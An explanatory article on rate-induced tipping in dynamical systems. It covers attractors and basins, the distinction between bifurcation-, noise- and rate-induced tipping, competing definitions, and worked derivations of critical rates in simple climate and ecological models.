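# Rate-induced tipping: how a system can lose a stable state that still exists

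## Attractors, basins and changing conditions

Rate-induced tipping, or R-tipping, is the loss of a stable state by a system whose outside conditions change too fast for it to keep up. The state still exists and remains stable, but it shifts as conditions change, and the system falls so far behind that it ends up in a different state, temporarily or permanently. The system would have kept up with a slower change of the same size. For example, *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) describes a type of nerve cell that adjusts to a slow rise in applied voltage, even up to very high levels, but fires if the voltage rises fast enough. Climate scientists and ecologists study the same effect in ocean currents, peat soils and animal populations.

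Rate-induced tipping is a concept from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time according to a rule. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguished it as a separate class from the better-known kinds of tipping caused by bifurcations and noise.

### State, parameter and equation of motion

The state of a system, written x, is whatever a model follows through time: the number of fish in a bay, say, or a long list of such numbers. A parameter, written λ, stands for an outside condition that affects how the state changes, such as water temperature. The equation of motion connects them:

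dx/dt = f(x, λ)

The left side is the speed at which the state changes, and f gives this speed for each combination of state and parameter. If λ stays constant, each starting state has exactly one future.

Whether a quantity counts as state or parameter is partly the modeller's choice. In their review of alternative stable states in ecology, Beisner et al. (2003) treat quantities that respond quickly to feedback from the rest of the model as state variables, and those that receive no feedback, or only very slow feedback, as parameters. In their example, fishing pressure is a parameter if a fleet takes its catch regardless of how many fish remain. If the fleet grows and shrinks with the stock, it is better to treat the fleet as a second state variable, as a predator of the fish.

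### Valleys, hilltops and basins

An equilibrium is a state at which f(x, λ) = 0, so the system stays there. It is stable if the system returns after a small displacement, and unstable if the displacement grows. The usual illustration is a ball that rolls downhill on a hilly landscape, with the ball's position representing the state. A valley floor is a stable equilibrium because the ball rolls back after a nudge, while a hilltop is unstable because even the slightest nudge makes the ball roll away.

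This picture of a ball in a valley is exact when the system has a single state variable. The rule f is then minus the slope of some height function V, which Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) write as f = −dV/dx in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*. Unlike a real ball, this one has no momentum. Its speed at each point equals the steepness there, as if it were rolling through syrup, so it never overshoots the valley floor.

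Ashwin and colleagues use a small example that is convenient for everything that follows:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here μ is a second parameter, positive for now. When λ = 0 and μ = 1, the speed is zero at x = −1 and x = +1. Between those points the speed is negative, so the ball drifts left towards −1. To the left of −1 it is positive, so the ball drifts right, also towards −1, which is therefore the valley floor. Beyond +1 the speed is positive and increasing, and the ball keeps moving right without limit, so +1 is the hilltop.

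The valley floor is an equilibrium, the simplest kind of attractor. Wieczorek and colleagues define an attractor as a compact invariant set (roughly, a bounded collection of states that the system does not leave once inside). The system must approach this set from all nearby starting states, and no smaller set within it can have that same property. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, like the regular rise and fall of predators and prey, or a chaotic motion that never repeats. Most of the theory of rate-induced tipping deals with equilibria.

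The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to the attractor. The basin boundary is the set of points that lie arbitrarily close to the basin without belonging to it. In the example, the basin is every x below +1 and the boundary is the single point +1. The boundary is usually a curve when there are two state variables and a surface when there are three, but in some systems it is a fractal.

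How firmly a valley holds the ball depends on its steepness and width. Steepness sets the relaxation time, which Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) define in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* as the time a small displacement takes to shrink by a factor of e, to about 37 per cent of its original size. For one state variable, it is 1 divided by the slope of f at the equilibrium, ignoring the minus sign. The slope in the example is −2√μ, so the relaxation time is 1/(2√μ), or half a time unit when μ = 1. Systems with many state variables recover at different speeds in different directions, and the slowest direction sets the relaxation time. In such systems, a displacement may even grow before it shrinks.

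The basin's width determines the smallest push that takes the ball out of it, which Morr and colleagues call the minimal critical shock. This is the distance from the valley floor to the nearest point outside the basin, here 2√μ, or 2 units when μ = 1. A system in a steep, narrow valley recovers quickly from small disturbances, but a moderate one is enough to dislodge it.

### Moving the ball and moving the landscape

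Beisner et al. describe two ways to get the ball out of its valley: move the ball, or alter the landscape beneath it.

If a system's state is pictured as a ball on a landscape of valleys and hills, a push to the state moves the ball but leaves the landscape unchanged. For example, a fish stock's birth and death rates may balance at three population sizes. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is an unstable threshold, which corresponds to a hilltop. The stock recovers from a light catch, but if one heavy catch takes it below the threshold, it falls to the low level and stays there. The outcome depends only on which side of the hilltop the ball lands.

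A change of parameter moves the landscape under the ball. If λ in the example goes from 0 to 0.5, the whole landscape shifts half a unit to the left without changing shape. The valley floor moves from −1 to −1.5 and the hilltop from +1 to +0.5. The ball is still at −1, but it is now on a slope and starts to roll.

Lowering μ, by contrast, brings the valley and the hilltop closer together. They are 2 units apart at μ = 1, 1 unit apart at μ = 0.25 and 0.2 units apart at μ = 0.01. The valley also gets flatter, so the relaxation time rises from 0.5 to 1 to 5 time units over the same values of μ. At μ = 0 the two equilibria merge into a single point that attracts the ball from the left and repels it to the right. When μ is below zero, there is no equilibrium. The speed is positive everywhere, so the ball rolls away wherever it starts.

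This is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation* describes as the collision and disappearance of two equilibria when a parameter passes a critical value. More generally, a bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's equilibria or other attractors at some parameter value, where they appear, vanish, or gain or lose stability. In shallow lakes, a standard example of the danger, added nutrients gradually reduce the stability of the clear-water state. Past a critical concentration, the lake loses its underwater plants and turns murky with algae.

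The example uses separate parameters for sliding and flattening, but in real systems one outside condition often causes both. For this reason, Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, tilt the textbook diagram of a fold so that the stable state moves noticeably while it is still some way from the point where it vanishes. Rate-induced tipping depends on this movement.

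### The frozen system and the moving equilibrium

When conditions change continuously, λ becomes a function of time and the equation of motion becomes dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)). The system then usually has no equilibrium in the strict sense, because a state where the speed is zero now will have a nonzero speed a moment later. The frozen system, which is the same equation with λ fixed at one value, does have valleys, hilltops, basins and relaxation times in the ordinary sense. Freezing the conditions at each moment gives a sequence of landscapes, and the moving equilibrium is the changing position of the valley floor through that sequence.

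The moving equilibrium serves only as a point of reference, as Wieczorek and colleagues note. The system does not follow it, because it does not solve the equation of motion. In the example, the valley floor is at −λ(t) − √μ, so it moves at speed −dλ/dt. A ball that stayed on the floor would have to move at that speed too. But f is zero on the floor, so the equation gives the ball a speed of zero. The two speeds match only if λ is not changing.

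To move along with the valley, the ball must sit partway up the slope behind the floor, and its distance from the floor is the lag. The moving equilibrium's position depends only on current conditions, while the ball's position also depends on how fast those conditions changed. Two systems under identical conditions can therefore be in different states if those conditions changed faster for one than for the other.

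The distinction hardly matters when conditions change slowly. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* treats change that is slow compared with the system's own timescales as a sequence of frozen systems, each with fixed conditions. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) states that a system starting on a stable equilibrium will follow it if the equilibrium exists along the whole path of changing conditions and the change is slow enough.

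Noise adds a random term to the equation, which Ashwin and colleagues then write as dx = f(x, λ(t)) dt + g(x) dW. Here W is Brownian motion, the running total of countless tiny random kicks, and g(x) sets the strength of the kicks. The kicks move the ball around the valley floor, and if enough of them happen to push the same way, they can carry it over the hilltop even if the landscape never changes.

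### Where the picture stops working

Not every system has a landscape. Hastings and colleagues point out that systems with many state variables, including ecosystems, usually have no height function V, and Ritchie and colleagues give a similar warning about their own drawing of the ball. With two or more variables, the rule f can drive the state round in a closed loop, and no surface runs downhill all the way round a loop. Mathematicians can often construct a substitute, called the quasi-potential, by adding noise to the system. The ball and its valley illustrate rate-induced tipping, but the definitions of attractor, basin and frozen system do not depend on them.

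### The puzzle

In the example with μ = 1, as λ rises from 0 to 3, the valley floor moves from −1 to −4 and the hilltop from +1 to −2. The frozen system's valley has the same depth and width at every value of λ, and its relaxation time is always half a time unit. There is no bifurcation and no noise. If λ rises slowly enough, the ball follows the valley and comes to rest at −4.

If λ now jumps instantly from 0 to 3, the ball is still at −1 but the hilltop is at −2, so the ball is on the wrong side of it. The ball moves away from the valley at an initial speed of (−1 + 3)² − 1 = 3 and never comes back. A sufficiently fast continuous rise has the same result. In both cases, the valley exists throughout and never becomes shallower. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes a competition between the pull back towards the current equilibrium and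 the drift of that equilibrium as conditions change. The drift can outpace the pull even if the equilibrium is locally stable at every fixed value of the conditions.

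## Three causes of tipping: bifurcation, noise and rate

Before rate-induced tipping had a name, researchers attributed sudden changes of state either to a slow change in conditions that removed the stable state or to random disturbances that knocked the system out of it. Neither explanation covers a system that is left behind because its stable state moves too fast for it to follow.

### How the third cause came to light

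Climate scientists have used both of the older explanations, noise and bifurcation. In 1976 Klaus Hasselmann proposed treating the weather as random noise that acts on slower parts of the climate, such as oceans and ice. Alfonso Sutera applied this idea in 1981 to a simple model of the Earth's heat balance and found random jumps between a warm and a cold climate, on average about every 100,000 years. Ashwin and colleagues recount that this average agreed with observations, but that random jumps could not explain why the real transitions seem to come at regular intervals. Timothy Lenton and others later described climate tipping as a parameter drifting past a bifurcation.

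The standard analysis of bifurcations assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, even from the disturbances that take longest to fade. Ashwin and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to expect this.

Several studies had already found that the speed of a change matters. In 1997 Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner found, in a simplified climate model, that a fast rise in carbon dioxide permanently shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation, while a slower rise to the same level only weakened it. In 2008 Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed a "critical-rate hypothesis" for ecosystems, in which a sudden burst of plant growth can outpace the grazers that normally keep it down. In 2011 Sebastian Wieczorek and colleagues showed in a model that peat soil heats up abruptly and releases its carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate, an event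 known as the compost bomb.

The classification grew out of discussions at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in autumn 2010. Ashwin and colleagues built directly on the peat study, which three of them co-wrote, and did not cite the other two studies.

### Definitions and tests

Ashwin and colleagues define each cause by how the system behaves relative to the quasi-static attractor, their term for the attractor of the frozen system. If this attractor is an equilibrium, it is the moving equilibrium.

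- **B-tipping:** the system's output "changes abruptly or qualitatively due to a bifurcation" of the quasi-static attractor.
- **N-tipping:** noisy fluctuations carry the system away from the neighbourhood of the quasi-static attractor.
- **R-tipping:** the system "fails to track a continuously changing quasi-static attractor".

Two interventions separate the pure cases: make the same change much more slowly, or remove the noise.

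| Cause | Same change, much slower | Same change, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| B-tipping | still tips | still tips |
| N-tipping | still tips | does not tip |
| R-tipping | does not tip | still tips |

Changing the parameter more slowly only postpones B-tipping, because no stable state remains nearby once the parameter reaches the critical level. In *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016) formally define B-tipping as occurring if, at every sufficiently slow rate, the system ends in a stable state that no continuous path of stable equilibria connects to the starting state. They prove that there must then be a bifurcation somewhere along the branch of equilibria on which the system started.

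Noise-induced tipping (N-tipping) can happen without any change in conditions. Hastings and colleagues note that noise limits how long a system with several stable states stays in any one of them. When conditions do change, a slower change can make N-tipping more likely, because there is more time for a rare run of fluctuations to tip the system. The system may later return, since the noise has not destroyed the state it left.

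Of the three types of tipping, only rate-induced tipping (R-tipping) disappears when the same change happens slowly enough. Testing for it means comparing whole runs in which the change has the same start, end and profile but a different speed. One record of a collapse is therefore rarely enough to identify the cause, and doing so usually takes a model or a repeatable experiment.

### One climate model, three ways to tip

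Ashwin and colleagues show each cause acting alone in the heat-balance model that Sutera had used, which Klaus Fraedrich first derived in 1979. Its only state variable is T, the average surface temperature of an ocean-covered planet in kelvins:

c dT/dt = ¼ s I₀ (1 − α(T)) − eσT⁴

The first term on the right is absorbed sunlight and the second is heat lost to space. I₀ is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance, 1,366 watts per square metre, and s is a multiplier, normally 1, that makes the sun brighter or dimmer. The constant c is the heat capacity of an ocean layer 30 metres deep, while e and σ set how strongly the planet radiates. The albedo α is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. The formula α(T) = a − bT² makes it rise as the planet cools, because a colder planet has more ice.

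This feedback creates two temperatures at which the planet's heat budget balances. The warmer one is stable, so the planet returns to it after a small disturbance. The cooler one is unstable. If the planet cools below it, cooling produces more ice, which produces more cooling, until the planet freezes over.

**Bifurcation.** The albedo coefficients stay fixed at a = 1.2 and b = 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, which puts the stable equilibrium at about 274 K and the unstable one at 161 K. The solar multiplier s then falls from 1 by 0.0004 per year. As the sun dims, the two equilibria approach each other, and they merge at about 196 K when s reaches 0.76, after nearly 600 years. With no equilibrium left, the temperature plunges. If the sun dimmed at half the speed, the equilibria would merge after almost 1,200 years and the planet would still freeze.

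**Noise** can tip the system while its parameters stay fixed. In this example, the sun stays at full strength, and a = 1.6927 and b = 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ put the stable valley floor at about 292 K (18 °C) and the unstable hilltop at 281 K. A random term with a strength of 1 per year typically moves the temperature by 3 or 4 K. Eventually, enough pushes in the same direction take it past the hilltop. Without the noise, it would stay at 292 K.

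**Rate.** There is no noise and the sun is constant, but both albedo coefficients shift smoothly to new values, a = 1.8168 and b = 1.835 × 10⁻⁵. The shift is controlled by a quantity λ, which rises from almost 0 to 1 according to dλ/dt = rλ(1 − λ). λ follows an S-shaped curve with the same start, end and shape for every value of the rate parameter r. The valley floor moves from 292 K to 303 K and the hilltop from 281 K to 294 K. They stay about 10 K apart, so there is no bifurcation.

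At r = 0.18 per year, the temperature falls behind the moving stable state but eventually catches up, whereas at r = 0.19 it never does and the planet freezes. Ashwin and colleagues put the critical rate at about 0.185 per year. The middle 80 per cent of the shift takes 24.4 years at the slower rate and 23.1 years at the faster one, so shortening it by about 15 months makes the planet freeze instead of warming by 12 K. Both durations are close to the model's relaxation time of about 26 years.

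The example proves that rate alone can cause tipping, but we can infer little from it about the real climate. Ashwin and colleagues adjusted a and b together so that the two equilibria never came close to merging, and there is no reason to expect that constraint to hold for real ice.

The critical rate is also uncertain. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, repeated the calculation and found a critical rate of about 0.175. Their system tipped at 0.18, a rate at which the original run had recovered. They do not explain the difference, but rounding is a plausible reason. The distance between valley and hilltop depends on a small difference between two large numbers, and adding 0.0001 to *a* changes it by about 6 per cent. In their noise case, the temperature jumps to a state near −300 K, which is below absolute zero. The model usefully illustrates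 mechanisms near its warm state but is unreliable far from it.

### Cases that strain the classification

If λ in the ball-and-valley example rises forever at a constant rate r, an observer moving with the landscape sees the valley and hilltop standing still, but closer together than in the frozen system. At r = μ they merge in a fold. Ashwin and colleagues do not count this as B-tipping, despite the resemblance. In B-tipping, the bifurcation parameter changes during the run and destroys the equilibrium. Here the bifurcation parameter is r, which stays constant during a run, and the system loses its ability to track an equilibrium that still exists. The slow-change test supports their view, because the ball follows the valley at any sufficiently small r. The change of viewpoint also works only for steady drift. It does not turn the problem into an ordinary bifurcation if the landscape speeds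 up and then slows down, as in the climate model.

Tipping is harder to classify when a system passes quickly through a fold, because both the bifurcation and the rate of change contribute. Wieczorek and colleagues sketch a system whose original stable state vanishes in a fold partway through the change. At low rates, the system drops to another stable state and follows it to the end, which is B-tipping. Above a critical rate, the system still leaves its original state because of the bifurcation, but the change is too fast for it to follow the second state, so it ends up somewhere else.

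Ashwin and colleagues also describe systems in which a fast enough change suppresses B-tipping, for instance because conditions cross a fold only briefly. In one of their diagrams, the system tips through a bifurcation when the change is slow, does not tip when the change is moderately fast, and tips again when the change is very fast. A single slow run would suggest pure B-tipping, while comparing only moderate and fast runs would suggest pure R-tipping. No single label covers such a system, so the useful description is a map of outcomes over the whole range of rates.

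A sudden step in conditions is the limit of an ever faster ramp. The formal theory requires conditions to change smoothly, so it covers the approach to this limit but not the step itself. The outcome of a step depends on which basin of the new landscape contains the system's old position, as in the earlier jump from λ = 0 to λ = 3. Hastings and colleagues picture R-tipping in general this way. In the climate model, a step would leave the temperature at 292 K, below the new hilltop at 294 K, so the planet would freeze. This is R-tipping because the same change is harmless when it happens slowly. A system that survives a step may still tip under a slower change, because some systems tip only at intermediate rates.

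A step in conditions differs from a shock to the state itself, such as one enormous catch of fish. Hastings and colleagues classify tipping caused by such a shock separately, as shock tipping, one of their seven types. They also add tipping from rare but very large random jumps, tipping whose likelihood depends on where a system is in a cycle, and tipping at the end of a long transient that had looked like a stable state. Most of these additions refine the noise category, and Hastings and colleagues say that shock tipping can count as a special case of it. Tipping after a long transient is a new category, since it needs neither noise nor any recent change in conditions. Fang and colleagues still use the original three causes.

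Noise and rate are also harder to tell apart when fluctuations are slow. In red noise, each value resembles the one before, so the noise can drift in one direction for a long time. Hastings and colleagues doubt that N-tipping and R-tipping can be strictly separated in such cases. For example, a decade of unusually dry years could count as either one large fluctuation or a fast change in rainfall, depending on whether the modeller puts rainfall in the noise term or in the parameter.

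### The dispute over the definition

The phrase "fails to track" doesn't specify how far behind a system must fall, or for how long. Ashwin and colleagues initially counted a system as tipped once its lag reached a fixed distance, the tipping radius. This suited their simplest examples, in which the basin boundary stays a constant distance from the moving equilibrium. But someone has to choose the radius. In the climate model at r = 0.18, the temperature lags and then recovers, and with a small enough radius this temporary lag would count as tipping.

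Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek replaced the radius with a definition based on where the system ends up, however far it lags behind the moving equilibrium on the way. The definition applies to parameter shifts, in which conditions start near one fixed level and settle at another. To remove the influence of the starting point, they consider the path of a system that started at its original equilibrium in the distant past. Irreversible R-tipping occurs at a given rate if this path reaches the moving equilibrium's final position for all lower rates but ends elsewhere at that rate.

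This end-point definition became standard. *Estimating rate-induced tipping via asymptotic series and a Melnikov-like method* (Kuehn and Longo, 2020) uses a version for systems with one state variable. *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors* (Alkhayuon and Ashwin, 2017) extended the definition to systems that start on a repeating cycle. Systems that start at different points on the cycle can end up in different states, so three outcomes are possible: tracking, partial tipping and total tipping. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) still uses the definition for a population in a shifting habitat, which either reaches the final position of its moving stable state or goes extinct.

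Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, argue that whether a system reaches the moving equilibrium is the wrong test for tipping when conditions never settle, and they give two main counterexamples.

In the first, dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt)), the moving equilibrium is at e^(rt) and grows exponentially. After any initial difference has died out, the system follows e^(rt)/(1 + r). With r = ½, for example, it stays at two-thirds of the equilibrium's value, so the lag grows without limit. An end-point definition extended to this case, or a definition using any fixed radius, would imply that the system tips at every positive rate. Yet its behaviour does not change qualitatively as r increases. Every starting state leads to the same path, and the system has no other state to move to.

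The other counterexample has a critical rate that the end-point criterion cannot identify. In dx/dt = −(x − rt)(x − rt − ½), a valley and a hilltop half a unit apart move at constant speed r. If r is below 1/16, a system that starts in the valley settles at a constant lag behind it, about 0.07 units when r = 1/32. If r is above 1/16, every path runs off to minus infinity in finite time. Because the lag never closes at any positive r, the end-point criterion counts the system as failing to track both below and above 1/16.

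Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau therefore define R-tipping without the moving equilibrium. They use a pullback attractor, a path that solutions are close to at any given time if they started long enough ago. The path is also forward attracting if nearby solutions converge on it as time goes on. R-tipping happens at the rate at which the path loses this forward attraction. By this definition, the exponential example never tips, and the other tips at a rate of exactly 1/16.

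The two definitions agree in many ordinary cases. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau use a theorem of Kuehn and Longo to show this, under some technical assumptions, for systems with one state variable whose conditions rise steadily from one level to another. For systems with more variables, they prove only that a known condition that guarantees tracking also guarantees forward attraction. When they wrote, it was not known whether the definitions always agree for these systems.

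Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek deliberately did not count temporary departures as tipping, because a system that makes a long detour and then returns still reaches the right end point. Wieczorek and colleagues later included many of these departures by looking at exactly the critical rate, where the system settles on an unstable state instead of an attractor. This works even if the system returns to the same stable state at rates just above and just below the critical one.

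Some systems make large detours without any such unstable state to mark the switch. This can happen when one variable reacts much faster than another, as in the peat-soil model that helped start the subject. The system still reaches the right end point at every rate, so by the end-point definition it never tips. Wieczorek and colleagues warn that a definition like Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's, based on a bifurcation of the pullback attractor, may miss these cases too. Counting them as tipping requires going back to a definition based on a chosen distance from the moving equilibrium, and the critical rate then depends on that choice. For a peat bog that burns and later regrows, choosing the distance would mean judging how much carbon loss is enough to matter.

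## How lag behind a moving equilibrium produces a critical rate

Like the ball in the moving valley, a system can keep pace with a moving equilibrium only by trailing behind it. The faster the equilibrium moves, the stronger the pull the system needs and, usually, the longer the lag. A critical rate arises because the pull within a basin of attraction is limited.

### Lag and the tipping radius

Ashwin and colleagues start with a linear model, in which the pull grows in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. For one state variable, it is

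dx/dt = −k(x − x̃)

Here x̃ is the position of the moving equilibrium, and k is the restoring rate, which equals 1 divided by the relaxation time. If the equilibrium moves at a constant speed v, the system falls behind until the pull, k times the lag, equals v. From then on the two move together, with

lag = v/k

The lag is therefore the distance the equilibrium travels in one relaxation time, 1/k. If k = 2 and the equilibrium moves at speed v = 0.5, the lag is 0.25. A system that starts on the equilibrium reaches 63 per cent of this lag after one relaxation time. The same equation describes a simple learning algorithm following a moving optimum, with the learning rate as k.

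A linear system cannot tip, because its pull toward equilibrium increases without limit as the system falls further behind. Ashwin and colleagues therefore apply the linear equation only up to the tipping radius, R. Under steady drift, the system tips if the lag, v/k, is greater than R, so the critical speed is kR.

With several state variables, the pull may be stronger in some directions than in others, so the lag depends on which way the equilibrium moves. Under steady drift, the system is safe if the lag would stay below R in every direction of drift, and certain to tip if the lag would exceed R in every direction. Otherwise, whether it tips depends on the direction of the drift.

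In the 2012 journal version, Ashwin and colleagues extended both conditions to equilibria that change speed and direction, by applying the conditions to the highest speed reached so far. Hobbs, Ashwin and colleagues corrected this mistake in *Erratum* (2013).

The original safety condition can fail for a system that spirals in towards its equilibrium. Suppose the system turns through 5 radians per time unit while its distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 1. If the equilibrium moves in a straight line at speed 1, the lag is only about 0.2, because the spiralling turns old lag away from the direction of drift. But if the equilibrium moves round a small circle at the same speed, in step with the spiral, new lag always adds to the old and the total reaches 1. For a tipping radius of 1, the system should be safe at any speed up to 5.1 according to the condition, but this circular motion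 tips it at any speed above 1.

Under the corrected criterion, the system is safe as long as the equilibrium's speed stays below βR/c, where c and β are constants chosen so that every disturbance shrinks at least as fast as c·e^(−βt). In the spiral example c and β are both 1, which gives the correct limit, R. For a single state variable, the new criterion is the same as the old one.

The original condition for guaranteed tipping fails even with one variable. If k = 2, R = 1 and the equilibrium moves only 0.1 units at a speed of 10, the formula v/k gives a lag of 5. But the equilibrium stops long before the lag can grow that large, so the system is never more than 0.1 units behind. The corrected paper offers no replacement for this condition. In the one-variable linear model, the lag behind an equilibrium that moves a distance D at speed v is smaller than both D and v/k. Tipping therefore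 requires D to exceed R and v to exceed kR.

### Slow parameters and sensitive equilibria

The v in these formulas is the speed of the equilibrium in state space. It equals the distance the equilibrium moves per unit of parameter change, multiplied by the rate at which the parameter changes. A slowly changing parameter can therefore still tip a system whose equilibrium is sensitive to it.

Suppose that k = 2 and R = 1, so that the critical speed is 2, and that the equilibrium moves 100 units for each unit of λ. If λ rises by 0.03 per time unit, the equilibrium moves at a speed of 3 and the system tips, even though λ takes 33 time units to increase by 1 and the relaxation time is only 0.5. Ashwin and colleagues suggest comparing the relaxation time instead with the time the equilibrium takes to travel one tipping radius. Here that time is a third of a time unit, which is shorter than the relaxation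 time.

Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019), in *When very slow is too fast*, found that gradual habitat deterioration can make the prey population collapse in a standard predator-prey model, even when the deterioration is slower than the slowest process in the model. The model's equilibrium can be very sensitive to habitat quality. In one version, the parameter for habitat quality changes by only about 0.11 over its whole permitted range, while the equilibrium density of predators falls from 2.8 to zero.

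The lag formula alone does not predict when this collapse happens. Siteur and colleagues had earlier estimated critical rates by assuming a steady lag. Vanselow and colleagues point out that this works only if the lag does not depend on the current value of the parameter, and in their model it generally does. The collapse in their model is temporary, but in a related model it can be permanent. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two populations follow their moving equilibrium when the rate parameter is 0.01, and both die out when it is 0.03.

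### Steady drift in the quadratic example

In a nonlinear model, the shape of the basin determines the critical speed, and nobody has to choose a tipping radius. The ball-and-valley example from earlier is simple enough to solve exactly:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Let λ rise at a constant speed v, and measure the ball's position relative to the landscape, as y = x + λ. The valley floor is then always at y = −√μ and the hilltop at y = +√μ. Since dy/dt = dx/dt + v, the equation becomes

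dy/dt = y² − μ + v

The drift has the same effect as lowering μ by v. If v is less than μ, the ball can come to rest relative to the landscape at y = −√(μ − v). At v = μ this resting place disappears in the fold described earlier, so the critical speed is μ.

With μ = 1 and v = 0.75, the drift is below the critical speed and the equation is dy/dt = y² − 0.25. The ball settles at y = −0.5, half a unit behind the valley floor, and stays there for as long as the drift continues. The linear formula predicts a lag of only 0.375 because the real pull is weaker at that distance than the formula assumes. The drift also makes the ball easier to dislodge. The point of no return is now at y = +0.5 instead of +1, so a sudden push of 1 unit would dislodge it, compared with 2 units in a motionless landscape. The ball also takes twice as long to recover from small disturbances.

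The critical speed also depends on where the ball starts. A ball that starts at y = 0.6 would roll back to the valley floor if the landscape were still, but at v = 0.75 it escapes. For a ball that starts at y = 0.5, the critical speed is 0.75 instead of 1. In general, according to Ashwin and colleagues, the critical speed is μ if the ball starts at or to the left of y = 0, and μ − y² if it starts between y = 0 and the hilltop.

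At v = 1.2, above the critical speed, the equation is dy/dt = y² + 0.2, and the ball escapes wherever it starts. Near y = 0 it drifts at only 0.2 units per time unit, so it takes 5.1 time units, about ten relaxation times, to get from the valley floor to the hilltop. It then runs off to infinity in less than one more time unit. An observer would see the lag grow and seem to level off before the ball suddenly escaped.

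The linear model overestimates the critical speed by a factor of four if the tipping radius is the full distance from valley floor to hilltop. The restoring rate and this distance are both 2√μ, so the predicted critical speed is their product, 4μ, while the true value is μ. The following figures for μ = 1 show why.

| Lag behind the valley floor | Pull in the linear model | Actual pull |
|---|---|---|
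| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 (the hilltop) | 4 | 0 |

The pull on the ball peaks halfway to the hilltop and then falls to zero, whereas the linear model assumes that it keeps growing all the way. The ball can keep up with a steady drift only if the drift is no faster than the strongest pull in the basin, which here is 1. In any one-variable landscape that slides along without changing shape, the critical speed is the steepest slope between the valley floor and the hilltop.

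Ashwin and colleagues correct the linear model by using an "effective tipping radius" of √μ/2, a quarter of the distance to the hilltop. This gives the right critical speed only because they calculated the radius from the known answer. The ball does not tip when its lag reaches this radius. At v = 0.75 it stays at exactly this lag, and just below the critical speed its lag is almost twice as large.

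### A shift that starts and stops

Real changes in conditions usually end. To model this, let λ rise from 0 to a final value Δ along an S-shaped curve:

λ = (Δ/2)(1 + tanh(rt))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and the rate parameter r sets how quickly. The curve is steepest at t = 0, when λ is halfway through its rise and increasing at a speed of Δr/2.

The derivative of tanh(rt) is r(1 − tanh²(rt)), so in the moving frame the ball obeys

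dy/dt = y² − μ + (Δr/2)(1 − tanh²(rt))

At the critical rate, the ball should leave the valley floor and come to rest exactly on the hilltop. An obvious candidate for such a path is

y = √μ tanh(rt)

which runs from −√μ in the distant past to +√μ in the distant future. Substituting it into the equation gives r√μ(1 − tanh²(rt)) on the left. On the right, y² − μ becomes −μ(1 − tanh²(rt)). Every term now contains the factor 1 − tanh²(rt), and dividing by it leaves

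r√μ = −μ + Δr/2

Solving for r gives the critical rate:

r_c = 2μ/(Δ − 2√μ)

When μ = 1, the critical rate is 1 for a shift of Δ = 4 and 2 for a shift of Δ = 3.

It remains to check that a slower shift is safe and a faster one is not. Let s = rt, so that λ follows the same curve in s at every rate. The equation becomes

dy/ds = (y² − μ)/r + (Δ/2)(1 − tanh²(s))

Only the first term depends on r. Between the valley floor and the hilltop, that term is negative, and it becomes more negative as r decreases. A ball in a slower shift therefore stays on the valley side of the critical path and returns to the valley floor, while a ball in a faster shift stays on the far side and escapes.

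If Δ is 2√μ or less, the formula gives no positive critical rate and the ball never tips. The ball starts on the valley floor, 2√μ to the left of the hilltop. The ball also moves left as the landscape does, so the hilltop can reach it only by travelling more than 2√μ. For μ = 1, a shift of 2 units or less cannot tip the ball, even if the shift is instantaneous. A longer shift leaves the ball's starting point outside the valley's new basin, which is called basin instability.

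Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, give the same result in a different notation. Their rate parameter ρ corresponds to 2r/Δ, so for Δ = 3 their critical value is 4/3 instead of 2. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) also uses 4/3. Both values describe the same shift, which has a peak speed of 3, so a published critical rate cannot be interpreted without the formula for the parameter shift.

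The formula can also be tested on the ice-albedo climate model discussed earlier, in which the planet froze at rates above about 0.185 per year. Expressed in terms of the basin's width w and the relaxation time τ, and adjusted for that model's definition of the rate parameter, it reads

critical rate = w/(τ(Δ − w))

The valley and the hilltop in the climate model were about 10 K apart, they moved by about 12 K on average, and the relaxation time was about 26 years. This gives 10/(26 × 2), or about 0.19 per year. The close match is partly luck, because the result depends on the small difference between 12 and 10, and changing either number by half a degree changes the result by a fifth or more. Even so, the calculation shows that the critical rate was so high because the shift was only slightly larger than the minimum needed to tip the planet.

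Few systems have a critical path that can be written as a one-line formula. For the rest, Wieczorek and colleagues recommend a numerical search that follows the path leaving the old stable state and adjusts r until the path ends on the unstable state at the edge of the new basin.

### Distance, speed and short bursts

Tipping the ball takes both distance and speed: even a shift of 100 units is harmless if it is slow enough.

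The moving-habitat model in *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* has the same two requirements, although its state is a population density at every point along a line rather than a single number. In simulations of a habitat about 25 units wide, the population survives any move of less than roughly 30 units, however sudden. For longer moves, it dies out if the rate exceeds a critical value. The paper proves that tipping occurs if the move is long enough, and that at low rates the lag shrinks in proportion to the rate, as in the linear model. The evidence for a single sharp threshold distance comes only from the simulations.

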